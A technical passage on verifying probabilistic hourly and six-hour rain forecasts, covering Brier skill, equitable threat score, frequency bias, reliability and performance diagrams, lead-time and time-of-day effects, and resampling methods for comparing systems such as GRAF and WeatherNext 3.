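Rain follows each probability exactly as often as it should, so every point lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The calibration is slightly better than at 12 hours, when the top two probabilities were too high. But the 48-hour forecasts are less sharp, with no probability above 0.60, and the other measures change a great deal:

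| Measure | 12 hours ahead | 48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| BSS | 0.358 | 0.146 |
| Frequency bias, cutoff 0.10 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Frequency bias, cutoff 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Frequency bias, cutoff 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| ETS, cutoff 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.117 |
| ETS, cutoff 0.30 | 0.361 | 0.202 |
| ETS, cutoff 0.60 | 0.353 | 0.103 |

### Why a fixed cutoff misleads

At a cutoff of 0.60, the frequency bias drops from 0.70 at 12 hours to 0.20 at 48 hours. The 48-hour probabilities sum to exactly 500, the number of events observed, so the system has not become too dry. As the place and time of the rain become less certain, a calibrated system has to move its probabilities towards the base rate, and fewer of them reach the cutoff. At 12 hours, 230 of the 500 events had a forecast of 0.60 or more, compared with only 60 at 48 hours, when the rest were spread over many hours with lower probabilities.

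At a cutoff of 0.10, the frequency bias rises from 3.0 to 4.0 because more hours are forecast to have at least a 10% chance of rain.

The change in bias also distorts the comparison of ETS, which falls by 71% at a cutoff of 0.60 but by only 44% at 0.30. At the 0.60 cutoff, the 48-hour forecasts have a frequency bias of 0.20, so their ETS could not exceed 0.19 even if every "yes" forecast were correct. The comparison is fairer if both lead times have the same bias. Counting all 100 forecasts of 0.60 and a random 400 of the forecasts of 0.30 as "yes" gives a bias of exactly 1 at 48 hours and an ETS of 0.195, compared with 0.357 at 12 hours.

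A longer lead time also reduces savings proportionally more for some users than for others. The user who can buy protection for €5 against a loss of €100 would save €34,000 with the 12-hour forecasts and €24,000 with the 48-hour forecasts. For the user whose protection costs €50, the saving would drop from €5,500 to €1,000. The first user keeps 71% of the 12-hour saving and the second keeps 18%, while BSS falls to 41% of its 12-hour value. Two days ahead, small probabilities are still useful to someone who acts on them, but few forecast probabilities are high enough to justify expensive protection.

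### Skill at 12 and 48 hours in the GRAF system

In October 2026, Hamill published scores at both lead times for the retrained neural network that postprocesses GRAF's hourly rain forecasts. The scores cover March, June, September and December 2025, with the hour-by-hour climatology as the baseline.

| Threshold | BSS, 12 hours | BSS, 48 hours | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 0.43 | 0.32 | 74% |
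| 1 mm | 0.34 | 0.24 | 71% |
| 5 mm | 0.12 | 0.08 | 67% |

The network was well calibrated at both lead times, so most of the decline must come from lower resolution. Rounding alone could explain why heavy rain seems to lose skill faster in the last column. Because the scores are given to two decimals, the share for 5 mm could be anywhere from 60% to 74%.

The decline with lead time also helps show how large an improvement is. At 0.25 mm, the original version scored 0.40 at 12 hours and 0.28 at 48 hours. If its score fell linearly between the two, it reached 0.32 at about 36 hours. The retrained version scored 0.32 at 48 hours, so retraining gained roughly half a day of lead time.

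Hamill also scored the roughest tenth of the terrain separately. Roughness here is the standard deviation of terrain height around each point, with weights that decrease with distance over about 60 km.

| Threshold, terrain and lead time | Original version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm, roughest tenth, 6 hours | 0.121 | 0.176 |
| 5 mm, roughest tenth, 48 hours | 0.078 | 0.116 |
| 0.25 mm, roughest tenth, 48 hours | 0.353 | 0.393 |
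| 0.25 mm, other terrain, 48 hours | 0.272 | 0.311 |

For heavy rain over rough terrain, the retrained network was nearly as skilful two days ahead as the original was six hours ahead. BSS for light rain was also higher over rough terrain than elsewhere. One likely reason is that mountains lift moist air in the same places from storm to storm, which makes the location of the rain more predictable.

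The September paper avoided the problem of a fixed cutoff by plotting results for a range of cutoffs at lead times of 6, 24 and 48 hours. At each lead time, the original network detected more events than the smoothed GRAF forecasts when the same share of "yes" forecasts was correct. The advantage was largest over rough terrain.

### WeatherNext 3

Google's WeatherNext 3 is a 64-member machine-learning ensemble that produces global forecasts of hourly rain on a 0.1° grid, up to 15 days ahead. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) trained it to produce separate forecasts of two satellite-based rain records, PARDIG and IMERG. They tested both forecasts on six-hour totals from 2024 at thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 4 mm, using IMERG, MRMS and rain gauges in turn as the truth.

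Both forecasts, one trained on IMERG and the other on PARDIG, had lower Brier scores than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the earlier WeatherNext 2 at every threshold and lead time. The improvement was greatest for light rain. The IMERG-trained forecast scored best against IMERG, while the PARDIG-trained forecast scored best against MRMS and gauges. Anyone testing against IMERG alone would therefore have picked the version that did worse against the independent observations.

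Rasp and colleagues did not evaluate amounts above 4 mm because too few events would have been correctly forecast to give reliable results. Even below that limit, they warn that the Brier scores for the higher amounts become very small and less reliable at long lead times. They report these scores as percentage changes from WeatherNext 2, which do not show how far ahead the forecasts remain better than climatology, because a system can keep a steady percentage improvement over its predecessor while both lose nearly all their skill.

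WeatherNext 3's probabilities for 1 mm in six hours were better calibrated against IMERG than those of the other two models, which were overconfident, and their calibration remained stable over the 15 days. The invented 48-hour forecasts show that stable calibration does not imply stable skill. The WeatherNext 3 probabilities came from the forecast trained on PARDIG, but IMERG could have influenced them indirectly because Rasp and colleagues trained both forecasts together in one model. A reliability diagram against MRMS would be a stricter test.

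### The first hours of a model run

ECMWF's ensemble was especially overconfident six hours ahead, because its members were too similar. Rasp and colleagues think the likely cause is spin-up, the period in which a weather model adjusts to its starting conditions. The estimated starting humidity, winds and clouds do not quite fit the model's physics, so the forecast rain can be unrealistic for several hours.

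Spin-up can make a forecast look worse at 3 hours than at 12, and it can hide a real decline in skill. Plotting the raw model's frequency bias against lead time helps reveal spin-up, provided each lead time covers the same hours of the day. Postprocessing can correct the average error from spin-up if it treats the early lead times separately.

Some verification studies leave out the hours affected by model spin-up. Accadia, Mariani and colleagues compared two regional models, QBOLAM and LAMBO, with ECMWF's global model in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts from Two Limited-Area Models over Italy*. QBOLAM first runs on a coarse grid from 12 UTC. Its operators discard the first 12 hours as spin-up and use the later hours to drive a run on a finer grid. The researchers scored all three models on the same calendar days, but LAMBO's forecasts started at 00 UTC and ECMWF's at 12 UTC the day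 before. Scoring the same days is necessary for a fair comparison, but it does not ensure that the forecasts have the same lead time.

### When the forecast becomes available

Lead time is usually measured from the nominal start of the forecast, but users have to wait for the observations to arrive and the model to run. Rasp and colleagues assume a seven-hour delay for WeatherNext 3. A forecast for six hours after the start would therefore arrive an hour too late to use, and they note that scores at that lead time have little practical importance.

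A run's input data can also be more recent than its nominal start time. A WeatherNext 3 run labelled 09 UTC uses satellite images up to 14 UTC, so for the first five forecast hours its input already includes images of the clouds at the hour being predicted. The model's large advantage at the shortest nominal lead times may come partly from these later images.

To compare systems as users experience them, we can choose a decision time and take the latest forecast available from each. Suppose two systems lose skill with lead time as the invented forecasts do, in a straight line from a BSS of 0.358 at 12 hours to 0.146 at 48. One system's forecasts arrive an hour after initialization and the other's arrive after seven. For rain 12 hours after the decision, the user has a 13-hour forecast from the first system and a 19-hour forecast from the second. The six extra hours lower the BSS by about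 0.035, so the slower system would need to be that much better at equal nominal lead times to match the faster one.

Rasp and colleagues used this approach to measure the benefit of starting WeatherNext 3 every hour instead of every six hours. At 16 UTC, a user of the hourly system has the run from 09 UTC, while a user of the six-hourly system has the run from 06 UTC, which is three hours older. The difference is zero at 13 UTC, when both have the run from 06 UTC, and grows by an hour each hour to five hours at 18 UTC. The cycle then repeats, and the average difference is 2.5 hours.

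The measured benefit matched this. When hourly rain forecasts were verified against IMERG using CRPS, starting forecasts more often added two to three hours of lead time, and the benefit was largest in the early hours of the forecast. The model was the same in both cases, so the gain came from fresher forecasts, and someone who always checks the forecast at 13 UTC would get none of it.

### Lead time and the hour of the day

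Researchers often score forecasts that start every six hours, at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. The 12-hour forecasts are then valid at those same hours, while the 15-hour forecasts are valid at 03, 09, 15 and 21 UTC. A difference between their scores may reflect the time of day instead of the lead time.

Suppose that rain exceeds the threshold 12% of the time at 20, 21 and 22 UTC, when afternoon showers are common, and 4% of the time at other hours. Suppose also that BSS is 0.20 in the showery hours and 0.40 in the others, whatever the lead time. Adding the penalties from all four start times gives these results:

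| Lead time | Base rate | BSS |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 hours | 4% | 0.40 |
| 14 to 16 hours | 6% | 0.30 |
| 17 to 19 hours | 4% | 0.40 |

Skill seems to drop sharply after 13 hours and recover at 17 hours, even though lead time has no effect. Using a separate climatology for each hour does not prevent this, because it accounts for how often rain falls but not for how hard the showers are to predict.

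Four evenly spaced start times a day cancel a smooth daily rise and fall, so the problem comes mainly from short, sharp peaks. With one start time a day, none of the daily cycle cancels. A 12-hour forecast might always be for the afternoon, for example, and a 24-hour forecast for the night.

The simplest remedy is to compare lead times that differ by a multiple of the interval between forecast starts, so that they cover the same hours of the day. Hamill's 12-hour and 48-hour scores can be compared because both cover the same four hours. Six-hour totals from four starts a day avoid the problem completely, because they cover all 24 hours at each lead time.

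Two starts a day are not enough to compare six-hour totals across lead times, because successive totals alternate between different halves of the day. This happened in Rasp and colleagues' comparison of operational forecasts from July and August 2026, which used starts at 00 and 12 UTC. They smoothed the curves with a 24-hour running average to make them easier to read, which also evens out the alternation.

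Regular steps in a curve can have other causes. When Rasp and colleagues tested hourly temperature and wind, they used short ECMWF forecasts as the truth. A fresh analysis replaced these every six hours, and the errors jumped each time. In the GRAF comparison, the smoothing width of the reference forecasts changes after 12 and 30 hours, so a small jump at those points might not reflect the weather.

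### How much independent evidence there is

A lead-time curve based on millions of points can still be uncertain. Suppose each start time supplies $m$ points, and the penalties at any two of them have correlation $\rho$. For estimating the average penalty, those points are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a million points and a correlation of only 0.01, the result is about 100. Doubling the number of points would add almost nothing, while doubling the number of independent days would halve the variance.

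In the October study, Hamill therefore combined all points from each start time into one BSS, which gave 447 values out of a possible 488 at each lead time. The 90% interval came from the Hodges-Lehmann method, which uses ranks to limit the influence of a few extreme scores. The method averages each value with itself and with every other value, then sorts the resulting 100,128 averages. The median of these averages estimates the typical score. The limits of the interval lie a set number of places in from each end of the sorted list, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test determines that number.

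The typical daily score can differ from the overall BSS, which is calculated after adding up the penalties from all days. Suppose climatology has a penalty of 90 on a wet day and 10 on a dry day, and the forecasts have penalties of 54 and 11. The daily scores are 0.40 and −0.10, with an average of 0.15, but the overall BSS is 0.35. Hamill kept the width of the rank-based interval but centred it on the overall BSS, so the width of the plotted band still describes uncertainty in the typical daily score.

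The method also treats the four start times in a day as independent. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average would be 2.5 times as large, and the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide. Hamill reports that the bands for the original and retrained versions were well separated, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. But an interval for the difference would be a more direct test, because each band describes only one version.

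### Comparing two systems on the same days

Two systems usually forecast poorly on the same days. *Testing the tests*, a study of how to compare forecasts, lists this among the reasons standard statistical tests can fail.

 *Testing the tests* also points out that errors are seldom independent from one time to the next.

Pairing the systems makes differences easier to detect because cases that are hard to forecast affect both scores, and much of that shared error cancels in the difference. Suppose each system's BSS has a standard error of 0.02, and the sampling errors of the two scores have a correlation of 0.95. If we ignored the correlation, the standard error of the difference would be 0.028, which is larger than a difference of 0.02. With the correlation included, the standard error is 0.006, and the same difference is more than three times its standard error.

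In the six-hour study, Hamill used a paired block bootstrap, which resamples whole days:

1. Draw 228 days at random from the 228 test days, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all points and all four start times from each chosen day together.
3. Calculate BSS for both systems on those days, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

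The neural network had a higher BSS at all 12 lead times and all three thresholds than the baseline that treated the hours as independent, and all 36 intervals for the difference excluded zero. The 36 results are not independent of each other, because they share the same days and many of the same storms. The intervals also account only for the choice of days, and not for the disadvantage the baseline had from using only 50 random draws.

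ETS needs a slightly different procedure because a dry day may have no events or "yes" forecasts to score. Accadia and colleagues used a resampling test that Hamill proposed in 1999.

The randomization test assumes that the two models are equally good, so it should not matter which contingency table belongs to which model. The MATS documentation's *contingency table statistical significance* page describes a version for forecast-verification software. For each valid time, the program randomly swaps or keeps the two models' tables. It then adds up the counts and calculates the difference in score. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of these differences shows how large a difference chance could produce.

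The test needs enough separate times. Ten days give 1,024 ways to swap the tables, but three days give only eight, so even the most extreme result from three days would occur by chance a quarter of the time in a two-sided test.

Accadia and colleagues applied the test to frequency bias as well as ETS, and found that differences in bias accounted for differences in skill between ECMWF and the regional models. An earlier eight-month study of northwestern Italy found no significant differences between three regional models. Such a result may only mean that the sample was too small, which is one reason to report an interval for the difference instead of just stating whether it is significant.

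### What to resample

Resampling days assumes that one day's weather is independent of the next. *Generation of scenarios from calibrated ensemble forecasts* (2015) makes this assumption explicitly for 92 days in spring 2013, which it resampled 500 times. The assumption is doubtful when a storm system lasts several days. To guard against such persistence elsewhere, one of Hamill's studies leaves a two-day gap between training and test data, and another keeps whole weeks together. Repeating the bootstrap with blocks of two to seven days would show whether the intervals widen.

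In studies of particular storms, the natural unit to resample is the whole storm. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) resampled entire events 5,000 times. Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain for days, so resampling their days separately would overstate the evidence.

*West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026) resampled blocks of the map instead of events. Its developers had too few independent events, and resampling those gave intervals that they considered unstable and too broad. Spatial blocks preserve the correlation between nearby points, but they show only how much the result depends on the places within the storms studied. A forecaster usually wants to know whether the result will hold in the next storm. If only a few storms are available, a very wide interval may accurately describe what we know.

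Resampling 2025 cannot show how the forecasts would score in a year with different weather. Hamill also chose several features of the six-hour network by comparing results from the test period, and acknowledges that this may have made the scores slightly too good. A second year of forecasts would address both problems.

### Differences between training runs

A neural network's skill also depends on the random seed, which sets its initial weights and the order of the training data. Among the five networks that Hamill trained for six-hour rain at a lead time of 72 hours, the BSS of the strongest and weakest seeds differed by 0.021 at 0.25 mm, 0.017 at 2.5 mm and 0.019 at 10 mm. These differences are about as large as the width of one bootstrap interval, which does not account for variation between seeds.

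At 10 mm, whether the network beat the baseline could depend on the seed. The network's advantage was only 0.015 to 0.02 across the lead times, and at 72 hours the weakest seed tied with the baseline.

Hamill had used that seed at every other lead time. For 72 hours, Hamill replaced it with one of the strongest and notes that the published scores there are therefore somewhat optimistic. At 0.25 mm, the network's advantage grew from 0.029 at 6 hours to 0.063 at 72 hours, but with the weakest seed it would have been only about 0.04 at 72 hours. The advantage probably does grow with lead time, but by less than the published scores suggest.

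If five seeds have a range of 0.02, the standard deviation between seeds is probably a little under 0.01. Two versions of a system, each trained with one seed, could then easily differ by 0.01 through chance in training alone. Training several networks for each version and comparing their average scores would reduce this problem. If only one network can go into service, its developers can choose it using separate validation data. They would need to compare BSS and calibration as well as the validation loss, because the loss for Hamill's weakest seed had seemed normal.

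## Reading the measures together when they disagree

BSS can fall by almost half while the best ETS stays the same. Suppose someone relabels the invented 12-hour forecasts without changing their order:

| Original probability | New probability | Observed frequency | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8,500 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 800 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 350 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 200 |
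| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 150 |

The ranking of the cases is the same, so a user can still produce the same sets of "yes" forecasts. The best ETS is still 0.361, but the cutoff that gives it moves from 0.30 to 0.60. BSS falls from 0.358 to 0.189 because the reliability term rises from 0.0002 to 0.0082, while the resolution term stays at 0.0172.

At a fixed cutoff, ETS can even be higher for the worse probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.60, it is 0.353 for the original forecasts and 0.361 for the relabelled ones. The mean threat score over the ten cutoffs from 10% to 100% also rises, from 0.283 to 0.314, because the exaggerated forecasts still produce hits at high cutoffs that few or none of the original forecasts reach. Loveday and colleagues found the same effect in six simulations. In each, doubling perfectly calibrated probabilities, with a cap at 100%, raised the mean threat score and made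 the Brier score worse. They conclude that neither the highest nor the mean threat score is a sound way to rank probability forecasts.

The relabelling also costs some users money. The user with a cutoff of 0.50, who pays €50 for protection against a loss of €100, would buy protection in 700 hours instead of 350. The total cost would be €51,500, compared with €44,500 with the original forecasts and €50,000 with no protection. This user would do better to ignore the relabelled forecasts, although their BSS is still positive. The user with a cutoff of 0.05 would not be affected.

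A Murphy diagram, which Loveday and colleagues recommend, shows such differences between users. It plots the average penalty against the cutoff $c$, with a penalty proportional to $1-c$ for each miss and to $c$ for each false alarm. For one-day-ahead forecasts of thunderstorms in Australia's tropical waters, the diagram showed that forecasters' edits made the automated forecasts worse for users with cutoffs between 22% and 29%, but better for those with cutoffs between 30% and 53%. A single score would have averaged the gain and the loss together. The forecasters had regularly kept probabilities just below 30%, the point at which the official outlook changes from "possible" to "likely".

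### The best yes/no forecasts can be poor probabilities

The yes/no forecasts at a cutoff of 0.30 had a negative BSS when issued as probabilities of 100% and 0%. The Brier score of such forecasts is the share of hours in which they were wrong. The table also shows the other cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Wrong hours | ETS | BSS as 100% and 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,170 | 0.225 | −1.463 |
| 0.30 | 530 | 0.361 | −0.116 |
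| 0.60 | 390 | 0.353 | 0.179 |
| 0.90 | 410 | 0.215 | 0.137 |

The forecasts with the highest ETS have a worse Brier score than climatology, while those at a cutoff of 0.90 have a positive BSS despite the lowest ETS in the table. To have a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 5%, yes/no forecasts must be wrong in fewer than $ns(1-s)$ hours, which is 475 here.

ETS and BSS disagree about the 350 hours with a forecast of 0.30. Changing them from "no" to "yes" turns 105 misses into hits but adds 245 false alarms, so 140 more hours are wrong. ETS still rises slightly, because its best cutoff for these forecasts is about 0.29. BSS falls, because the Brier score penalises a miss and a false alarm equally when the only choices are 0% and 100%. A "yes" therefore improves it only where rain is more likely than not. Both results are valid. They differ because ETS measures how well the "yes"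 forecasts matched the rain, while BSS is scoring each "yes" or "no" as a claim of certainty that the original probabilities did not justify.

### The performance diagram

A performance diagram shows how yes/no forecasts change with the cutoff. Its vertical axis is the hit rate, $H=a/(a+c)$, and its horizontal axis is the success ratio, $S=a/(a+b)$, which is the share of "yes" forecasts that were correct. Each cutoff gives one point, and joining the points gives a curve. A perfect forecast lies in the upper right corner.

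Frequency bias and the threat score follow from the two axes:

$$\text{frequency bias}=\frac{H}{S},\qquad \frac{1}{\text{threat score}}=\frac{1}{H}+\frac{1}{S}-1$$

Equal frequency biases therefore lie on straight lines from the lower left corner, and equal threat scores lie on curves. The original and relabelled forecasts give the same points, but at different cutoffs:

| Cutoff, original | Cutoff, relabelled | Hit rate | Share of "yes" forecasts correct | Frequency bias |
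|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The curve shows how well the forecasts rank the cases but not whether the percentages are right. The best place to compare two systems is where their curves cross the same frequency bias line, not at the same cutoff.

The diagram also depends on the base rate. In the invented data, "yes" forecasts issued at random are correct 5% of the time, so forecasts without skill lie on a vertical line at 0.05, near the left edge. With a base rate of 40%, the line would be at 0.40. A forecaster who always said "yes" would then have a threat score of 0.40, higher than the 0.387 of the best forecasts in the invented data. Baldwin, Brooks and Flora (2024), in *Performance Diagrams Based on Skill Scores*, note that many diagrams leave out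 the no-skill area, and propose replacing the axes with skill scores measured against random forecasts. *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System* (2026) keeps the usual axes but adjusts the highest threat score for the base rate.

A cross around each point can show sampling uncertainty. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes a version based on 1,000 resamples of the individual "yes" and "no" entries. For rain on a grid, those crosses would be far too small, and resampling whole days would be better.

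### Two sets of six-hour forecasts with nearly the same curve

Hamill's six-hour forecasts are a real case of similar ranking but different BSS. The neural network and the baseline started from the same six hourly probability distributions. The baseline drew an amount from each hour independently, added the six amounts, and repeated this 50 times. Its forecast probability was the share of totals above the threshold.

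On the performance diagrams for 12 and 48 hours ahead, the network's and baseline's curves were close and often overlapped. The network's highest threat score was only 0.004 to 0.010 above the baseline's at thresholds of 0.25, 2.5 and 10 mm. But its BSS was higher by about 0.015 to 0.063 at all 12 lead times and all three thresholds, though the 10 mm result at 72 hours depended on the random seed.

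The reliability diagrams explain much of this. When the baseline gave the 0.25 mm event a 90% probability, the event occurred only about 77% of the time at 12 hours and 71% at 48 hours, compared with about 90% for the network at both lead times. Hamill concludes that the network's advantage lies mainly in calibration.

That conclusion is convincing for light rain but less so for 10 mm. At 48 hours, the network's probabilities for 10 mm were too low and the baseline's were too high by a similar amount. Noise from using only 50 draws may account for more of the difference in BSS there. Splitting both Brier scores into reliability and resolution would show how much each contributed.

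Hamill also argues that the comparison isolates the effect of the relationship between hours, because both methods used the same hourly distributions. But the network had other inputs, including terrain, the time of day and the texture of the rain in the original GRAF forecast, so some of its improvement could come from correcting errors in the hourly distributions.

Hamill chose not to relabel the baseline's probabilities, partly because its 90% forecasts would drop to about 77%, leaving few high probabilities. The performance diagrams suggest that this loss might be small. If the baseline's highest-ranked cases verify as often as the network's, relabelling would give them similar probabilities, with most of the high ones coming from the baseline's 100% forecasts. This could be tested by fitting the new labels on the training days and scoring them on the test days. Hamill's stronger objection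 is that relabelling each threshold separately can produce inconsistent probabilities, such as a higher chance of 10 mm than of 2.5 mm. The network avoids this because its probabilities all come from one distribution.

### Why independent hours make the forecasts overconfident

If the hours were independent, the chance that at least one would be wet would be

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_6)$$

If six hours each have a 30% chance of rain and are independent, the chance of rain at some point in the six hours is 88%. Wet hours tend to come together, which makes that chance lower. Suppose a rain area has a 50% chance of arriving. If it arrives, each hour independently has a 60% chance of rain, and if it doesn't, all six hours stay dry. Each hour still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of rain at some point in the six hours is about 50%.

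In one of Hamill's forecasts, for a point in Oregon in December 2025, the hourly chance of any precipitation ranged from about 22% to 78%. If the hours were treated as independent, the chance of any precipitation over the whole period would be at least 94%. The network gave about 90%.

The right way to combine hourly probabilities depends on the weather. Last and Skowronski (1990), in *Probability Theory and Its Implication on Precipitation Forecasting*, consider two successive periods with a 50% chance of rain each. If the uncertainty is whether a slow storm will reach the area, the chance of rain in at least one period is about 50%. If a front will certainly bring showers but might arrive in either period, the chance is about 100%. For scattered showers that form independently, it is 75%.

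Last and Skowronski consider independence reasonable for summer showers, but later work suggests that assuming it still gives probabilities that are too high. In *Re-Evaluating Estimates of Temporally-Downscaled Climatological Precipitation Probabilities*, Hirsch describes a 1979 formula for the chance that two 12-hour periods are both wet. It multiplies the lower probability by the higher one raised to a power, where 1 means independence and 0 means complete dependence. The powers fitted to observations in the Upper Midwest were 0.55 for October to March and 0.70 for April to September. If each period has a 50% chance of being wet, the chance that at least one is wet is then 66% in the cool season and 69% in the warm season, compared with 75% under independence. Consecutive hours are probably even more closely related than 12-hour periods.

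For heavier totals, assuming that the hours are independent makes the range of possible amounts too narrow. Suppose the rain in each of six hours has a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm. The mean total is 12 mm whether or not the hours are correlated, but the standard deviation of the total is about 7 mm if the hours are independent and about 14 mm if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Too narrow a range pushes many probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which could explain why the baseline was also overconfident at 10 mm.

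### From a pattern to its cause

It is worth checking that all the scores cover the same cases before looking for a meteorological explanation. The combination of scores can then help show what to examine next.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low ETS, frequency bias far from 1 | Unsuitable cutoff; raw model amounts too high or too low | Choose a cutoff on other days that gives a bias near 1, then recalculate ETS |
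| Good ETS, poor BSS | Miscalibrated probabilities; yes/no forecasts scored as 100% and 0% | Draw the reliability diagram; relabel using other days and score again |
| Good calibration, BSS near zero | Probabilities too close to climatology; event too rare for high probabilities | Look at the histogram and resolution term; try shorter lead times and the cutoffs that users need |
| Good pooled scores, poor regional scores | Differences in climate counted as skill; wet regions dominate; regional errors cancel | Use local climatology; score each region; check that climatology itself scores zero |

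If ETS is still low once the bias is near 1, the forecast probably puts rain in the wrong places or hours, and adjusting the amounts will not help. When two systems have different biases, much of the difference in their scores may disappear once the biases are made equal, as Munim and colleagues found for radar forecasts.

When BSS is poor, the groups on the wrong side of the halfway line in the reliability diagram are lowering it. Replacing each forecast probability with the observed frequency shows how much of the problem is calibration. For the relabelled forecasts at the start of this section, this would raise BSS from 0.189 to 0.362. If BSS had stayed near 0.189, the forecasts would have needed better information about the weather.

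Calibrated forecasts can have almost no skill even if they vary. Suppose a system forecasts 3% for half of the 10,000 hours and 7% for the other half, and the event occurs at exactly those rates. The BSS is only 0.008. But for a very rare event, forecasts with a low BSS can still give useful warnings, so verifiers should check the Murphy diagram at low cutoffs before dismissing the forecasts.

Regional differences can also change which system looks better on a performance diagram. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two-day temperature forecasts from HRES and two machine-learning models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, at two grid points in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*. The three systems ranked in the same order at both points, but their combined curves crossed when the counts from the two points were added in either of two published ways. Pic and colleagues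 show that this cannot happen if the counts are added at cutoffs that give every system the same frequency bias at each place, interpolating between cutoffs where necessary. For rain, plotting a separate curve for each region is a simpler first check.

### What to report beside the scores

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) includes a checklist that covers the base rate, the cutoff and how it was chosen, the contingency table, and the unit used for resampling. Hourly rain also needs details of the observations and the climatology. A minimum set would be:

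- The event, including the threshold, the length of the period, and whether the probability is for a point or an area.
- The observations, how they were matched to the forecast grid, and any quality limit. Hamill required a radar quality index above 0.5 for hourly rain but an average above 0.6 for six-hour totals, so the two sets of scores cover somewhat different places.
- The dates, forecast start times and lead times, with the number of days, the number of cases and the base rate.
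- The cutoff, the reason for choosing it and the data used to choose it, with all four counts from the contingency table.
- The number of forecasts and events in each probability group.
- The climatology used for BSS, including its source and years, and whether it varies by place, season and hour.
- The method of combining places, either by adding counts and penalties or by averaging separate scores.
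- An interval for each important difference between systems, and whether it comes from resampling hours, days or storms.

The counts in each probability group are especially useful. With the fifteen numbers in the invented table, a reader can calculate the frequency bias and ETS at every cutoff, draw the reliability diagram, and calculate the BSS against a constant base rate. If the groups combine different probabilities, the reader also needs each group's mean forecast, and the BSS will be approximate.

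A report should also give the number of regions, thresholds and lead times examined. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), a protocol for testing forecasts meant for smallholder farmers, warns against basing the main claim on whichever subset scored best. If two systems were equally good in 20 independent regions, testing each region at the 5% level would still have a 64% chance of finding a "significant" difference in at least one.
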